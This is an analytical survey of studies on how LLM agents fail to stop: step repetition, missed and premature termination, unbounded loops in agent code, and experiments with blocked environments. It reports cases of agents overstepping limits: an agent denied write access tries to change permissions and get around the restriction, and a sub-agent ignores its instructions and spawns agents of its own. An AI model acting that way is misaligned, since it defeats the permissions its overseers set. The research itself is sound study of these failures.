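A table in the appendix gives the clearest evidence on what drives these errors. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT with two open-source models, Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion). The table covers 400 traces, 100 for each combination of system and model, so its counts can be read as percentages of runs. The last row adds up the labels for all fourteen failure types.

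| | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| All fourteen types | 293 | 213 | 801 | 580 |

With Qwen, almost every ChatDev run shows unawareness of termination, and only one shows premature termination. In MetaGPT, only three runs show unawareness of termination, while almost half show premature termination. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the systems themselves or from how the annotator reads their logs.

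The systems' designs may explain the difference. ChatDev divides the work into phases and subtasks. For each subtask, two agents converse until either writes a set marker. One run therefore contains many conversations that a model must end, and missing a single marker may be enough for the whole run to get the label. In MetaGPT, each role follows a written procedure and passes its product to the next role. This leaves less conversation to prolong, but a role can pass on an unfinished product. Qwen's MetaGPT runs also have 51 labels for missing or incomplete verification, compared with 16 in ChatDev, which fits this account.

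Nobody has tested it, though. The two systems differ in prompts, roles and the number of model calls as well as in how they end. The documentation consulted for the survey of seventeen frameworks also did not establish what form MetaGPT's stop signal takes. Isolating the effect of the stopping rule would require changing only that rule within one system.

The annotator, o1, may also have mistaken some routine feature of ChatDev's log format for a missed ending, since a label on 94 or 97 of 100 runs is suspiciously uniform. Another table in the same appendix counts against this as the whole explanation. It has the label on only two of about thirty ChatDev runs, and if the format alone triggered the label, the others should have had it too.

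When CodeLlama replaces Qwen in MetaGPT, unawareness of termination rises from 3 runs to 76 and step repetition from 35 to 99. MetaGPT's apparent protection against overruns therefore depended on a model good enough to follow the procedure. Premature termination is about equally common in CodeLlama's two systems, at 25 and 26, so the systems no longer show the opposite patterns they showed with Qwen. Architecture seems to affect which stopping error a fairly capable model makes, while a weak model makes most of them in any architecture.

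Some runs are labeled both as continuing too long and as stopping too early. Of the 100 ChatDev runs with CodeLlama, 97 have the first label and 25 the second, so at least 22 have both. In these runs, one conversation may drag on while another breaks off, or the agents may repeat themselves for a while and then quit with the work undone. The annotator may also not separate the types well. By the same arithmetic, at least 90 of Qwen's ChatDev runs are labeled with both step repetition and unawareness of termination. Many of these pairs may describe a single episode, so adding up the three percentages would count such episodes twice.

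A comparison using the stronger GPT-4o agrees with the Qwen figures, but only at the level of categories. On 100 programming problems, ChatDev had more failures than MetaGPT in the category that includes step repetition and unawareness of termination, and fewer in the category that includes premature termination. Cemri and colleagues attribute the first difference to MetaGPT's written procedures and the second to ChatDev's separate phases for testing and review. Both categories also include failures unrelated to stopping.

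Cemri and colleagues single out AppWorld for premature termination. Its supervisor talks to one service agent at a time and holds the user's passwords and contact details, which the service agents have to ask for. A run can therefore end because a detail never reached the agent that needed it. In one trace from the March version, the supervisor tells the phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent reads in the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it tries the email address anyway without mentioning this. After a few failed attempts, the supervisor marks the task as failed. Cemri and colleagues use the trace to illustrate withheld information, but it also shows how a supervisor can give up on a task that one more question would have solved.

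OpenManus and HyperAgent, by contrast, stand out for step repetition. Each system ran on its own benchmark, so these profiles can't be used to rank the designs.

### Stopping errors in failed and successful runs

Cemri and colleagues compared ChatDev and MetaGPT runs that solved their task with runs that didn't, hiding the outcome from the annotator. They conclude that unawareness of termination appears "almost exclusively in failed runs" and call such failures critical bugs that are highly likely to derail a task.

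Their table gives only percentages, but the group sizes can be worked out. The figures for successful ChatDev runs are all multiples of 10%, and those for failed ones multiples of 5%, which fits groups of 10 and 20. The MetaGPT figures are multiples of one twelfth and one eighteenth, which fits 12 and 18. This makes 30 runs per system, the number of problems in the programming benchmark ProgramDev, and 10 successes out of 30 matches the 33.33% that they report for ChatDev elsewhere. In numbers of runs, the table then looks like this:

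| | 22 successful runs | 38 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 4 | 8 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 0 | 4 |
| Premature termination | 0 | 2 |

The claim rests on four runs, two of 20 failed ones in ChatDev and two of 18 in MetaGPT. Failed runs are also in the majority, so a label that had nothing to do with success would often land only on them. If someone placed four labels at random on four of the 60 runs, the probability that all four fell on failed runs would be

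(38/60) × (37/59) × (36/58) × (35/57) ≈ 0.15.

A pattern that arises by chance about 15% of the time is weak evidence, and it is weaker still because the table covers fourteen types, any of which could show such a pattern by chance. Five of the fourteen appear only in failed runs. Premature termination is one of these, but it has only two labels, and two randomly placed labels would both fall on failed runs about 40% of the time. Step repetition occurred in 18% of the successful runs and 21% of the failed ones, so there is no sign that it determines the outcome.

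The ribbon conversation also complicates the claim. Cemri and colleagues describe the assistant's solution as correct, although the run has the label and never produced a boxed answer. Whether such a run counts as a success depends on how the benchmark scores a refusal.

Missed endings and task failure are still quite plausibly correlated, because an agent that can't solve a problem has more reason to keep trying, and so more opportunity to overrun, than one that solves it at once. In that case the failure would cause the overrun rather than the reverse, and a better stopping rule would save money without solving more tasks. The larger collection could show whether the correlation is real if someone matched all its labels to task outcomes. That would also help explain why *MAD* includes a ChatDev run on ProgramDev, with GPT-4o, that is marked for ignoring another agent's input, while the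 table has no ChatDev run with that failure. The table must be based on other runs or other labels.

### How far the figures carry

A labelled log records what happened under one set of rules. It can't show what the team would have done with a different stop phrase, another model or five more turns, which one would need to know to identify a cause. In the ribbon case, the cause became clear only from the harness documentation. The same label on another trace may well have a different cause.

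The percentages are also not failure rates for systems in use. Cemri and colleagues chose systems for their variety and gave each one tasks of the kind it was built for, such as writing a chess program or fixing a known bug. They left out closed products such as Manus, a commercial general-purpose agent, because the full traces may not be available. Failures also varied considerably with the task, even when the system and model stayed the same. With AG2 and GPT-4o, the category that includes step repetition and unawareness of termination averaged 0.53 labels per trace on school mathematics and 1.19 on olympiad problems. A company whose agents work on long, open-ended jobs could see far more of these failures than the study found, or fewer if its harness enforces tight limits.

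The models range from GPT-4 and CodeLlama (2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). Replacing CodeLlama with the newer and larger Qwen reduced unawareness of termination in MetaGPT from 76 runs in 100 to 3, but in ChatDev only from 97 to 94. Newer models therefore need their own counts for each architecture, since the 2025 figures can't be scaled down by one general factor.

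## Later studies of agent logs, on newer models

Log studies published in 2026 still find agents that repeat steps, continue after finishing or stop too early. The strongest models seldom fail because of repetition, and more often fail because they declare success after a weak check. Most of these studies examine single agents, so they show whether a model detects the end of a task but omit errors that arise between agents.

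### Repetition in successful runs

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applies the Berkeley labels to a single agent that diagnoses computer outages. In each task, taken from the IT operations benchmark ITBench, the agent receives alerts, logs and metrics from a faulty system and has to find the component that caused the fault. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes what appear to be the same traces. There are 310, 100 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 105 each with the open models Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Neither publication reports who or what assigned the labels, or how well the labels agree with human judgement.

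Step repetition was the most common failure for all three models, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini. It also appeared in 71% of Gemini's successful traces and 59% of its failed ones. These figures can't all describe the same runs, because repetition in at least 59% of 100 traces would mean at least 59 instances. The counts may cover only failed runs. If so, GPT-OSS-120B's count is higher partly because it failed more often, since it found on average 12.4% of the true causes, compared with 75.5% for Gemini.

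Repetition was more common in successful runs than in failed ones, by 12 points. With about 100 traces, that gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that repetition helps. But it gives no reason to think repetition causes failure, and neither did the Berkeley comparison of successful and failed runs. With Kimi K2, over 90% of the successful runs contained repetition. Sebin and colleagues point out that an agent may have to query the same metric several times to see whether a service is recovering. They suggest that Gemini sometimes fails because it doesn't iterate enough.

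Repetition looks worse on another measure in the same paper. Jha and colleagues also counted tool calls that duplicate an earlier call, which made up about 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's calls. Most of the duplicates were failed calls that the agent sent again without correcting them, and the researchers found no evidence of productive re-analysis. Both results can be true, since a run can waste many calls and still reach the right answer. Whether a repeated step is wasteful also depends on whether anything changed since the first one. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of small models on command-line tasks, includes this condition in its definition, counting a repeated step only "absent any material change in state".

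Misjudged endings are more closely tied to failure, at least with Kimi K2. Sebin and colleagues report "+46%" for premature termination and "+43%" for unawareness of termination. These are probably percentage-point differences between failed and successful runs, because their "52 percent increase" in incorrect verification for Gemini equals the difference between the 66% and 14% that Jha and colleagues give. Gaps this large are unlikely to arise by chance in 105 runs, so they are better evidence than the four runs behind the Berkeley claim. But a run that ends before meeting its objectives has usually failed, so the link between premature termination and failure is almost automatic. For unawareness of termination, it is still unclear whether the overrun caused the failure or the agent kept going because it couldn't find the fault.

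Jha and colleagues also report a prevalence for each of the fourteen Berkeley types, supposedly in their own traces. Their figures for the three stopping errors match Berkeley's to the decimal, and they list 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input, though their traces involved only one agent. These percentages are almost certainly Berkeley's own, so they don't count as a replication.

Results published on Hugging Face for newer models on 59 tasks of this kind suggest that longer runs don't generally score higher. GPT-5.5 averages 31 turns per task and scores 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averages 83 turns and scores 30%. Models that investigate too long tend to report side symptoms as causes. These results compare different models, so an individual model might still benefit from more turns.

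### Failures on command-line tasks

*CLI-Universe* (2026) ran each model twice on every task in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, and used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, to identify the main error in each failed run. Step repetition accounted for 0–7% of failures in the frontier models and 23% in the paper's own 32-billion-parameter model. The frontier models failed mostly through poor verification, a class that includes premature termination. For Anthropic's Opus, 36% of failures came from checks too shallow to catch the error.

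*Terminal-World* (2026) has examples of both kinds of failure from another 32-billion-parameter model. In one task, the agent wrote small competing programs called "warriors". After one lost, it wrote a new one. The conversation then reached the context limit, and the harness summarised it. The agent announced a new strategy but wrote exactly the same program again. The harness contributed to this repetition because its summary had dropped the details of the earlier attempts.

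In another task, the agent had to fix layout warnings in a document by replacing words with synonyms from a given list. It ignored the list and put in arbitrary shorter words. Before declaring the task complete, it checked that no warnings remained, but not that the new words came from the list.

### Stopping errors as formal rules

The Berkeley labels are short descriptions that an annotator has to interpret. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, turn similar descriptions into rules that a program called AgentScope applies to a trace. In slightly simplified form, the three rules on stopping are:

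- Termination miss: some step *f* gives a final answer, and continued(*f*, later steps) is true.
- Premature termination: goalMet(last output, required content) is false.
- Step loop: for some *t* and *k*, loopRepeat(steps *t* − *k* to *t* − 1, steps *t* to *t* + *k* − 1) is true.

A language model evaluates each function. For loopRepeat, for example, the model checks whether a group of steps repeats the previous group without visible progress.

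Suppose a user asks an agent when a bridge opened and wants an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. The trace has six steps:

1. The agent searches for the bridge.
2. It opens a page that gives the year 1932.
3. It writes an explanation, the answer 1932 and a confidence of 95%.
4. It opens the same page again.
5. It opens the same page once more.
6. It writes "1932" and stops.

Step 3 is a final answer, but three more steps follow, so this is a termination miss. Steps 4 and 5 form a step loop with *k* = 1. The premature termination rule also applies, even though the run stopped too late, because the rule checks only the last output, and "1932" has no explanation or confidence level. AgentScope keeps all three findings as candidates and has a model choose the one that best explains the bad result.

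The paper can't show how often agents make these errors, because the researchers planted them. They inserted failures of ten types into successful runs of three agent systems, producing about 30 traces for each type, and checked all 303 traces by hand.

With GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, AgentScope identified the right error type in 42–46% of the traces. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 scored 18–21% when given the list of types without the rules. The scoring is generous, because a trace counts as correct if any predicted type is right. Bi and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for stopping errors, so it is unclear how well the rules detect them. The loop rule is the slowest to check, at about 85 seconds per trace, because the program compares many pairs of segments.

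The paper also describes a real loop, from an older collection of human-annotated traces called Who&When. A web-browsing agent kept clicking the same page, and the view never changed. The system recorded that it was in a loop, but this did not stop the run. The orchestrator sent more precise instructions, the agent kept clicking, and the run ended only when a content filter rejected one of the orchestrator's own requests. The annotators had marked an earlier, unproductive search as the mistake, so anyone counting errors from their labels would miss the loop.

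### Agreement as a stopping rule

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 such tasks, most with teams of three, five or seven agents. A standard debate ended when the agents agreed, so agents that agreed too soon could end the run prematurely. If they still disagreed at the round limit, usually five, a moderator chose the answer.

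The study covers 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. GPT-5.4-nano did most of the labelling. Of these debates, 1,913 (59.6%) were labelled as premature consensus, meaning that agents converged too early or followed the majority without checking the answer independently. In another 834, about a quarter, the group kept switching between answers, which resembles a livelock, although the round limit ended it. The debaters were open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, well below the frontier of 2026.

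The labels are better documented than in most of these studies. Three people annotated each of 200 failed debates, and their sets of detailed labels overlapped by 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.84 against the final human labels, a score that is lowered by both missed and false labels.

Pitre and colleagues report premature consensus in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. But the prompt for labelling failed debates implied that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successful ones hid the outcome. The paper also includes 152 pairs of debates, each with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question, and the annotating model wasn't told which was which. It found premature consensus in 134 of these 304 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. Much of the original gap may therefore come from hindsight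 in the labelling or from harder questions in the failed debates. The label is also somewhat unstable, since two annotation runs agreed on only 81% of the paired debates (kappa 0.62).

Debates that ended after one round reached the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones, probably because agents agree quickly on easy questions.

### Bug reports and a survey of developers

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied repairs to agent software instead of traces. They sampled 385 faults from 13,602 closed bug reports and merged code changes in 40 repositories. Two of the researchers sorted the faults and resolved disagreements by discussion, but the paper reports no agreement score for the fault types. They put 38 faults, about 10%, in a category that covers defective termination logic and uncontrolled loops, but also bad scheduling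 and delegation. In one case, AutoGen failed to stop its agents because of faulty termination logic. The study doesn't count termination and loop faults separately, so those in this category make up at most about 10% of the sample. The methods section mentions a rule linking execution loops to incorrect termination conditions, but neither appears among the categories in the results, so the rule is best read as an illustration.

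In the accompanying survey of 145 developers, several mentioned agents that continue after reaching their goal, and some multi-agent developers mentioned circular task dependencies. One wrote that agents "sometimes keep running even after solving the task", calling outside services until they hit the service provider's rate limits. Another described workflows that waited for human approval because the code never triggered the next step. These comments confirm that stopping errors happen in practice, but the survey doesn't measure how often.

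### Where the schemes differ

| Study | Material | Who labelled, and agreement | Stopping errors | Rates refer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 1,642 traces, models up to early 2025 | o1, kappa 0.77 with people | Step repetition, unaware of termination, premature termination | All failure labels |
| Jha and colleagues, Sebin and colleagues | 310 single-agent traces, three models of 2025 | Not reported | Same three | Successful or failed runs |
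| *CLI-Universe* | Failed single-agent runs, frontier models and a 32B model | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Same three | Failed runs, one cause each |
| Bi and colleagues | 303 traces with planted failures | Researchers planted and checked them | Step loop, termination miss, premature termination | No natural rates |
| Pitre and colleagues | 3,211 failed debates, open models | GPT-5.4-nano, F1 0.84 against people | Premature consensus, oscillating consensus | Failed debates, several labels each |
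| Shah and colleagues | 385 software faults | Two researchers, by discussion | Part of "agent lifecycle and state" | All faults |

Studies that start from the Berkeley taxonomy mostly keep its three stopping errors, while others divide failures differently. In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) compiled 36 types of failure from 55 earlier studies. Their list includes stopping too early and circular reasoning, but has no type for continuing after the task is done. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives a new list for each benchmark. Its list for command-line tasks includes premature termination, while shallow validation and misread causes dominate its list for software repair.

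The rates differ so much partly because they count different things. Repetition appeared in 59–71% of Gemini's ITBench runs, while *CLI-Universe* counts repetition only when it is the main cause of a failure, as it was in 0–7% of frontier models' failures. An agent that repeats a search and then fails because of a shallow check is labeled for repetition in the first study but not in the second.

Some runs also fit one definition but not another. In *Blind Spots*, an agent is unaware of termination if it continues after success or after "futility is established", which would cover the ribbon conversation. The termination miss rule requires a final answer, so it applies to that conversation only if the judge accepts a refusal as a final answer. If a turn limit cuts a run off halfway, the run counts as premature termination under Bi and colleagues' rule, but not in *Blind Spots*, where the agent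 has to declare the task complete. Premature consensus doesn't always end a run. In about one in six of the debates where it appeared, the agents went on to ignore a correction in a later round.

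## Loops without limits in published agent code

A log shows a loop only after the agents have run, but the program code can show beforehand whether anything would end it. Hou and colleagues searched the code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for loops that no limit in the harness is certain to stop. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, about 0.7% of those searched.

### Three conditions

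Hou and colleagues call this fault an infinite agentic loop. Code has the fault if it meets three conditions:

- It contains a feedback path, a route by which the outcome of a step can lead back to the same step. The outcome may be a model's reply, a tool's result, an error or another agent's message.
- The path includes a costly step, such as a call to a model or a tool, or a step that makes stored data grow, such as adding a message to the conversation.
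- No effective bound covers the path.

The term describes code rather than individual runs, so a project can contain such a loop for years while every run leaves it after two or three rounds. A run can also waste a lot of work without one. The ribbon conversation had a limit of 15 messages, so its repeated refusals wouldn't count. The definition also excludes agents whose lack of progress shows only in the content of their messages, such as an agent that keeps rewording the same search until it reaches its cap.

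A user could deliberately trigger some of the loops without limits in published agent code. Someone who can't change the code may still submit a document or a task that leads the model to keep requesting tools. A loop that always ended in the developer's tests may therefore not end when an attacker supplies the input.

### An exit that is not a bound

The main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project, in code that connects agents to models from the Chinese company Moonshot. In simplified form, the code does the following:

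1. It sends the conversation to the model.
2. It reads a label on the reply that gives the reason why the model stopped writing.
3. If the model requested a web search, it adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
4. If the label is "tool_calls" or is missing, it goes back to step 1. Otherwise it returns the reply.

This loop normally ends when the model stops requesting searches and writes an answer. That exit depends on the model's output, and the code sets no limit on rounds or time.

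Suppose the model requests another search nine times out of ten, independently each time. The loop then makes ten calls on average, and the probability that it never ends is zero. But about one run in 200 makes more than 50 calls (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005), and the number of calls has no upper bound. A limit of 20 rounds would set one regardless of the model's output. Real requests also aren't independent, because if the searches keep returning nothing useful, the model may have the same reason to search again every time.

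Each round costs more than the last because the code resends the entire conversation every time. If a conversation starts at 2,000 tokens and each round adds 1,000, ten calls send 65,000 tokens in total, and a hundred calls send 5.15 million. Eventually the conversation exceeds the model's context limit and the provider will probably reject it, so the loop isn't strictly infinite. The run would then end with an error, but all the earlier rounds would still have to be paid for.

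The code also contains a `break`, a command that leaves a loop, but if the model requests only some other tool, the `break` ends only the inner loop that goes through the requested tools. The label is still "tool_calls", so the outer loop, which should also have ended, calls the model again with the same conversation.

### Whether a limit covers the loop

A limit prevents a runaway loop only if it restricts the repetition that could continue indefinitely. Suppose a writer agent is capped at ten turns, with one model call per turn. When it finishes, a reviewer model checks the draft, and if the reviewer rejects it, the harness restarts the writer with a fresh count. The writer's cap works as intended on every pass, but nothing limits the number of passes, so the writer could make 1,000 calls in a hundred passes. Capping the outer loop at five passes would limit the writer to 50 calls.

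Hou and colleagues check whether a limit applies to whatever controls the repetition or to code that encloses the whole loop. They also accept a framework's default limit, or one that depends on a configuration setting, if it covers the loop. This makes their count of loops without limits cautious, because a user could still change such a setting.

NVIDIA's published code for a virtual assistant contains a loop with no limit on the number of retries. The code calls a model and leaves the loop if the reply contains a tool request or usable text. If the reply is empty, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again. If the model kept returning empty replies, the loop would continue and add another copy of the message each time.

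Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI handles the same problem differently. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* that the agent retries after an empty reply. If all the retries fail, it tells the user that the model didn't respond, and the run ends.

Loops can also arise when code hides errors. In LiteRAG, a smaller project, the harness asks a model for a plan until it gets an acceptable one. If the code can't read the plan, it discards the error message and asks again. If the model always used the wrong format, the loop would never end, and the operator might see no error.

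### How the search works

Hou and colleagues built a program called IAL-Scan, which analyses code without running it. It works in six steps:

1. It makes an inventory of every point in the code that repeats something, calls a model or a tool, adds to stored data, or sets a limit or an exit. Frameworks express these things differently, so the program translates eight of them into one vocabulary.
2. It draws a map, with arrows from each step to the steps that can follow it. Some loops become visible only here. In LangGraph, for example, one line can declare that the tool step follows the model step, and another that the model step follows the tool step. Neither line looks like a loop, but together they form one.
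3. It finds the circles on the map, where the arrows lead from a step back to itself. At this stage it ignores exits and limits.
4. It removes circles that are usually harmless, such as code that reads a long list page by page.
5. For each remaining circle, it works out what decides whether another round follows, and whether a limit covers the circle.
6. It gives a language model, GPT-5.5, the relevant pieces of code and asks it to dismiss false alarms. The model can remove candidates but can't add any.

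The first five steps left 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced them to 74. Two researchers reviewed these by hand. They agreed on 70 before discussion and finally confirmed 68. The six false alarms were all real loops with a limit that the program had missed, such as a counter outside the loop or a default of three rounds.

### What the 68 loops have in common

| Pattern | Loops | Projects |
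|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chat without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the process | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

Multi-agent chats account for only 14 of the 68 loops, but they affect more projects than any other pattern. AutoGen, which many developers use for such chats, accounts for 22 loops, and LangGraph for 23. The study doesn't adjust these counts for how many of the 6,549 projects use each framework, so they don't show which framework is riskier.

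All 68 loops lack a strong bound by definition. The other root causes overlap. In 28 loops, a tool's result can trigger another attempt, and in 26, stopping depends on the model. Only 23 are labeled "missing exit", so the other 45 presumably have an exit that the run may never take, as in bisheng.

A simpler check would miss many of these loops. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a test for workflow steps with no path to an exit. The loop in bisheng would pass this test because it has a path to an exit.

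The 0.7% figure is a share of projects, not of runs, so a project with one user counts as much as one with thousands. The sample covers Python applications with at least one GitHub star and excludes tutorials and the frameworks themselves. Hou and colleagues list high bills for model use as a possible effect of 65 loops, but they infer this from the code and don't show that any of the 68 loops ever ran away.

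### How many loops the search misses

Hou and colleagues also tested whether a general coding agent could find these loops. They gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, three minutes for each of the 264 projects with candidates. It found 50 of the 68 loops but raised 140 alerts in all, compared with IAL-Scan's 74. It used about 142,000 tokens per project, while IAL-Scan used about 4,200. A simpler method, in which GPT-5.5 read the files one at a time, found only 23 of the loops.

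The comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 loops are its own confirmed findings, so it can't miss any, and the 264 projects are those where it had already found something suspicious. Codex also hit the time limit or an error in 75 projects, so it might have found more with a longer limit.

The two alternatives also flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan hadn't, and the researchers confirmed seven more loops among them. The 264 projects therefore contain at least 75 such loops, of which IAL-Scan found 91%. The true share could be lower, because all three methods may have missed some of the same loops. The researchers didn't apply a second method to the other 6,285 projects, so the count of 47 affected projects is a minimum.

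GPT-5.5 may also have dismissed some real loops in the first run. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the same 264 projects, the model received the same 340 candidates but kept 73 in the second run and 70 in the third, including 64 and 60, respectively, of the 68 confirmed loops. The first run had only six false alarms, so at least three alerts in the second run and at least four in the third were new. The paper doesn't report whether any of the new alerts were genuine.

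This variation also makes it hard to tell which parts of IAL-Scan matter for finding loops. When the researchers switched off one part of the code analysis at a time, the program still found 60 to 62 of the 68, about as many as the complete version did in its third run. However, switching off the framework translation raised the number of false alarms from 6 to 215.

### Loops and early endings in bug reports

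Bug reports provide evidence of loops that actually ran. Chen and colleagues studied reports on two command-line agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, and two frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. Among 3,037 reports with enough discussion or a proposed fix, they found 255 failures that depended both on a particular model reply and on how the harness handled it. In 33 of the 255, the agent repeated the same or an equivalent action until it reached a limit or the user stepped in. Another nine were hangs, in which the agent stayed busy or waiting without visible progress. Some of these cases had a working limit, unlike the loops that IAL-Scan looks for.

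In one report, Gemini CLI tried to replace text that wasn't in the file. The edit failed, and the agent kept rereading the file and repeating the mistake until it reached the iteration limit or the user closed the session. Tool requests with a value that the tool or the harness couldn't handle triggered 19 of the 33 loops. The outcome of such requests depended heavily on the harness. In LangChain, 11 of 12 reported cases ended in a crash. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model so that it can try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became loops. These numbers don't show that crashing is the better design, because users are unlikely to file a bug report when a model corrects its mistake on the second attempt.

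Two reports on Codex show how a limit can cover too little. In the first, an orchestrator started a sub-agent with a copy of its own conversation and a note to treat the next message as its task. The sub-agent ignored the note, acted as a second orchestrator and tried to start sub-agents of its own. A turn limit on each agent wouldn't stop agents from delegating this way indefinitely. In the second, a command ran past its time limit and the harness killed it, but a process the command had started survived and kept the output channel open. The harness kept waiting for the output to end because the time limit didn't cover that process.

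The same collection includes runs that ended too early. In one, Codex wrote that it was continuing and would return only when the work was complete, but its turn had already ended. A user suggested that the program notify people when a run stops unexpectedly. A developer replied that there was little they could do except improve the model through training. Chen and colleagues class this as a silent error. Silent errors are their largest group, with 108 reports, but they don't count early endings separately.

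Frameworks also contain faults that application developers can't fix by setting a limit. In *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026) sorted 409 repaired bugs from five frameworks. In 20 of them, agents acted in the wrong order, left out a step, stopped early or continued unexpectedly. Most of the published examples that concern stopping are cases of stopping too early. In AutoGen, a workflow with several loops ended at once because the framework failed to track the loops and couldn't start any agent. In SmolAgents, a manager that had to run two web searches in parallel gave its final answer before it had both results.

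In another 14 of these bugs, the framework silently ignored a user's setting. Zhang and colleagues' example concerns the number of graphics processors, not a turn limit. But if a framework silently ignored a turn limit, IAL-Scan would probably count the loop as covered, because it reads the setting without testing whether it works.

Estimates of how often developers meet these problems differ widely. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) labelled bugs in agents that developers had built themselves. The bugs caused endless loops in only 0.9% of the Stack Overflow cases (probably about nine) and 0.5% of the GitHub cases (probably about one), while they caused crashes in 60.6% and 47%. These figures probably understate loops, because a crash produces an error message that a developer can post, while a loop that ends at a cap may show up only as a higher bill. The data end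 in March 2025, and the number of Stack Overflow posts peaked in 2023.

In *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute 21.63% of failures to task termination. They also report that about 8% of cases involve tools or agents that call each other repeatedly until the system enforces an iteration limit. The figures come from 8,710 developer discussions, which GPT-4 summarised and counted, and the researchers checked 500 of the summaries by hand. The introduction gives 25.6% for termination, but a later passage assigns that figure to problems with tools and outside services, so at least one of these attributions is probably wrong. The termination category is also much broader than endless loops, since it includes tasks that never complete properly. The researchers add that loops are harder to interrupt from outside when many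 tasks run at once, but they give no measurements.

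## Experiments that measure when agents stop

Researchers who study logs and bug reports have to judge afterwards when an agent should have stopped. In an experiment, they can create the reason to stop themselves. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and introduced faults into the agents' working environment. Six of the twelve faults are barriers that only outside help can remove, such as a folder the agent can't write to. Three prevent testing but leave the repair possible, and two clear up after one or two failed calls. In the remaining one, the reported bug is already gone. Eight model configurations worked on the tasks with and without faults, for a total of 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

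### A read-only folder

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a Python library for database queries. The administrator account owned the folder with the source code, so the system blocked the agent's attempt to edit a file. The agent checked who owned the folder and tried to change the permissions, but the system blocked that too. By then, the agent had enough information in the log to conclude that only someone with higher privileges could help. But it kept retrying the edit, tried to get around the restriction, worked on a throwaway copy of the code, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

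A program marks the step when the evidence becomes sufficient, using a separate rule for each fault. For the read-only folder, the rule requires a refused edit plus either proof of ownership or a refused attempt to change the permissions. For a lost connection to the sandbox (the isolated computer where the agent works), the rule requires three failures in a row, because the temporary version of this fault returns the same error twice before it clears.

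The paper's introduction places the sufficient evidence in the sqlparse run at step 5, but the case record in the appendix places it at step 13. Either way, the agent had at least 67 steps left. The rules don't prove that a repair is impossible, so a few more steps can be reasonable, but 67 are hard to justify.

### How long agents continue

Across the six barriers that required outside help, agents gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls. About one run in five ended within ten steps of gathering the evidence, and 33.5% used all 80 steps.

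The agents could stop honestly at any time by calling the completion tool, marking the result as unverified and explaining why. In a second set of runs, Chen and colleagues added a tool for escalating the problem to a human and told the agents to use it for lasting faults in the environment. The table orders the models by how often they solved the tasks when the environment had no fault.

| Model | Solved without a fault | Used all steps, no escalation tool | Used all steps, with the tool | Escalated, with the tool |
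|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% |

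The overall figure of one third averages models that behave very differently. The two best and the two worst at repairs almost never ran out of steps, while the four in the middle did so in 40–90% of runs, so stopping did not improve steadily with repair skill. Qwen3-Coder 30B, the weakest, ended 96.5% of its blocked runs in an accepted way without the escalation tool, because it tends to submit what it has and mark it as unverified. That habit scores well on an impossible task whether or not the model has understood what is blocking it.

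Long runs also differ in how repetitive they are. When the sandbox disappeared early in the run, Kimi and Haiku each made more than 70 calls on average after the evidence that it was gone. Exact repeats of earlier calls made up 79% of these calls for Kimi and 6% for Haiku. A harness that looks for identical calls would catch Kimi's loop but miss most of Haiku's.

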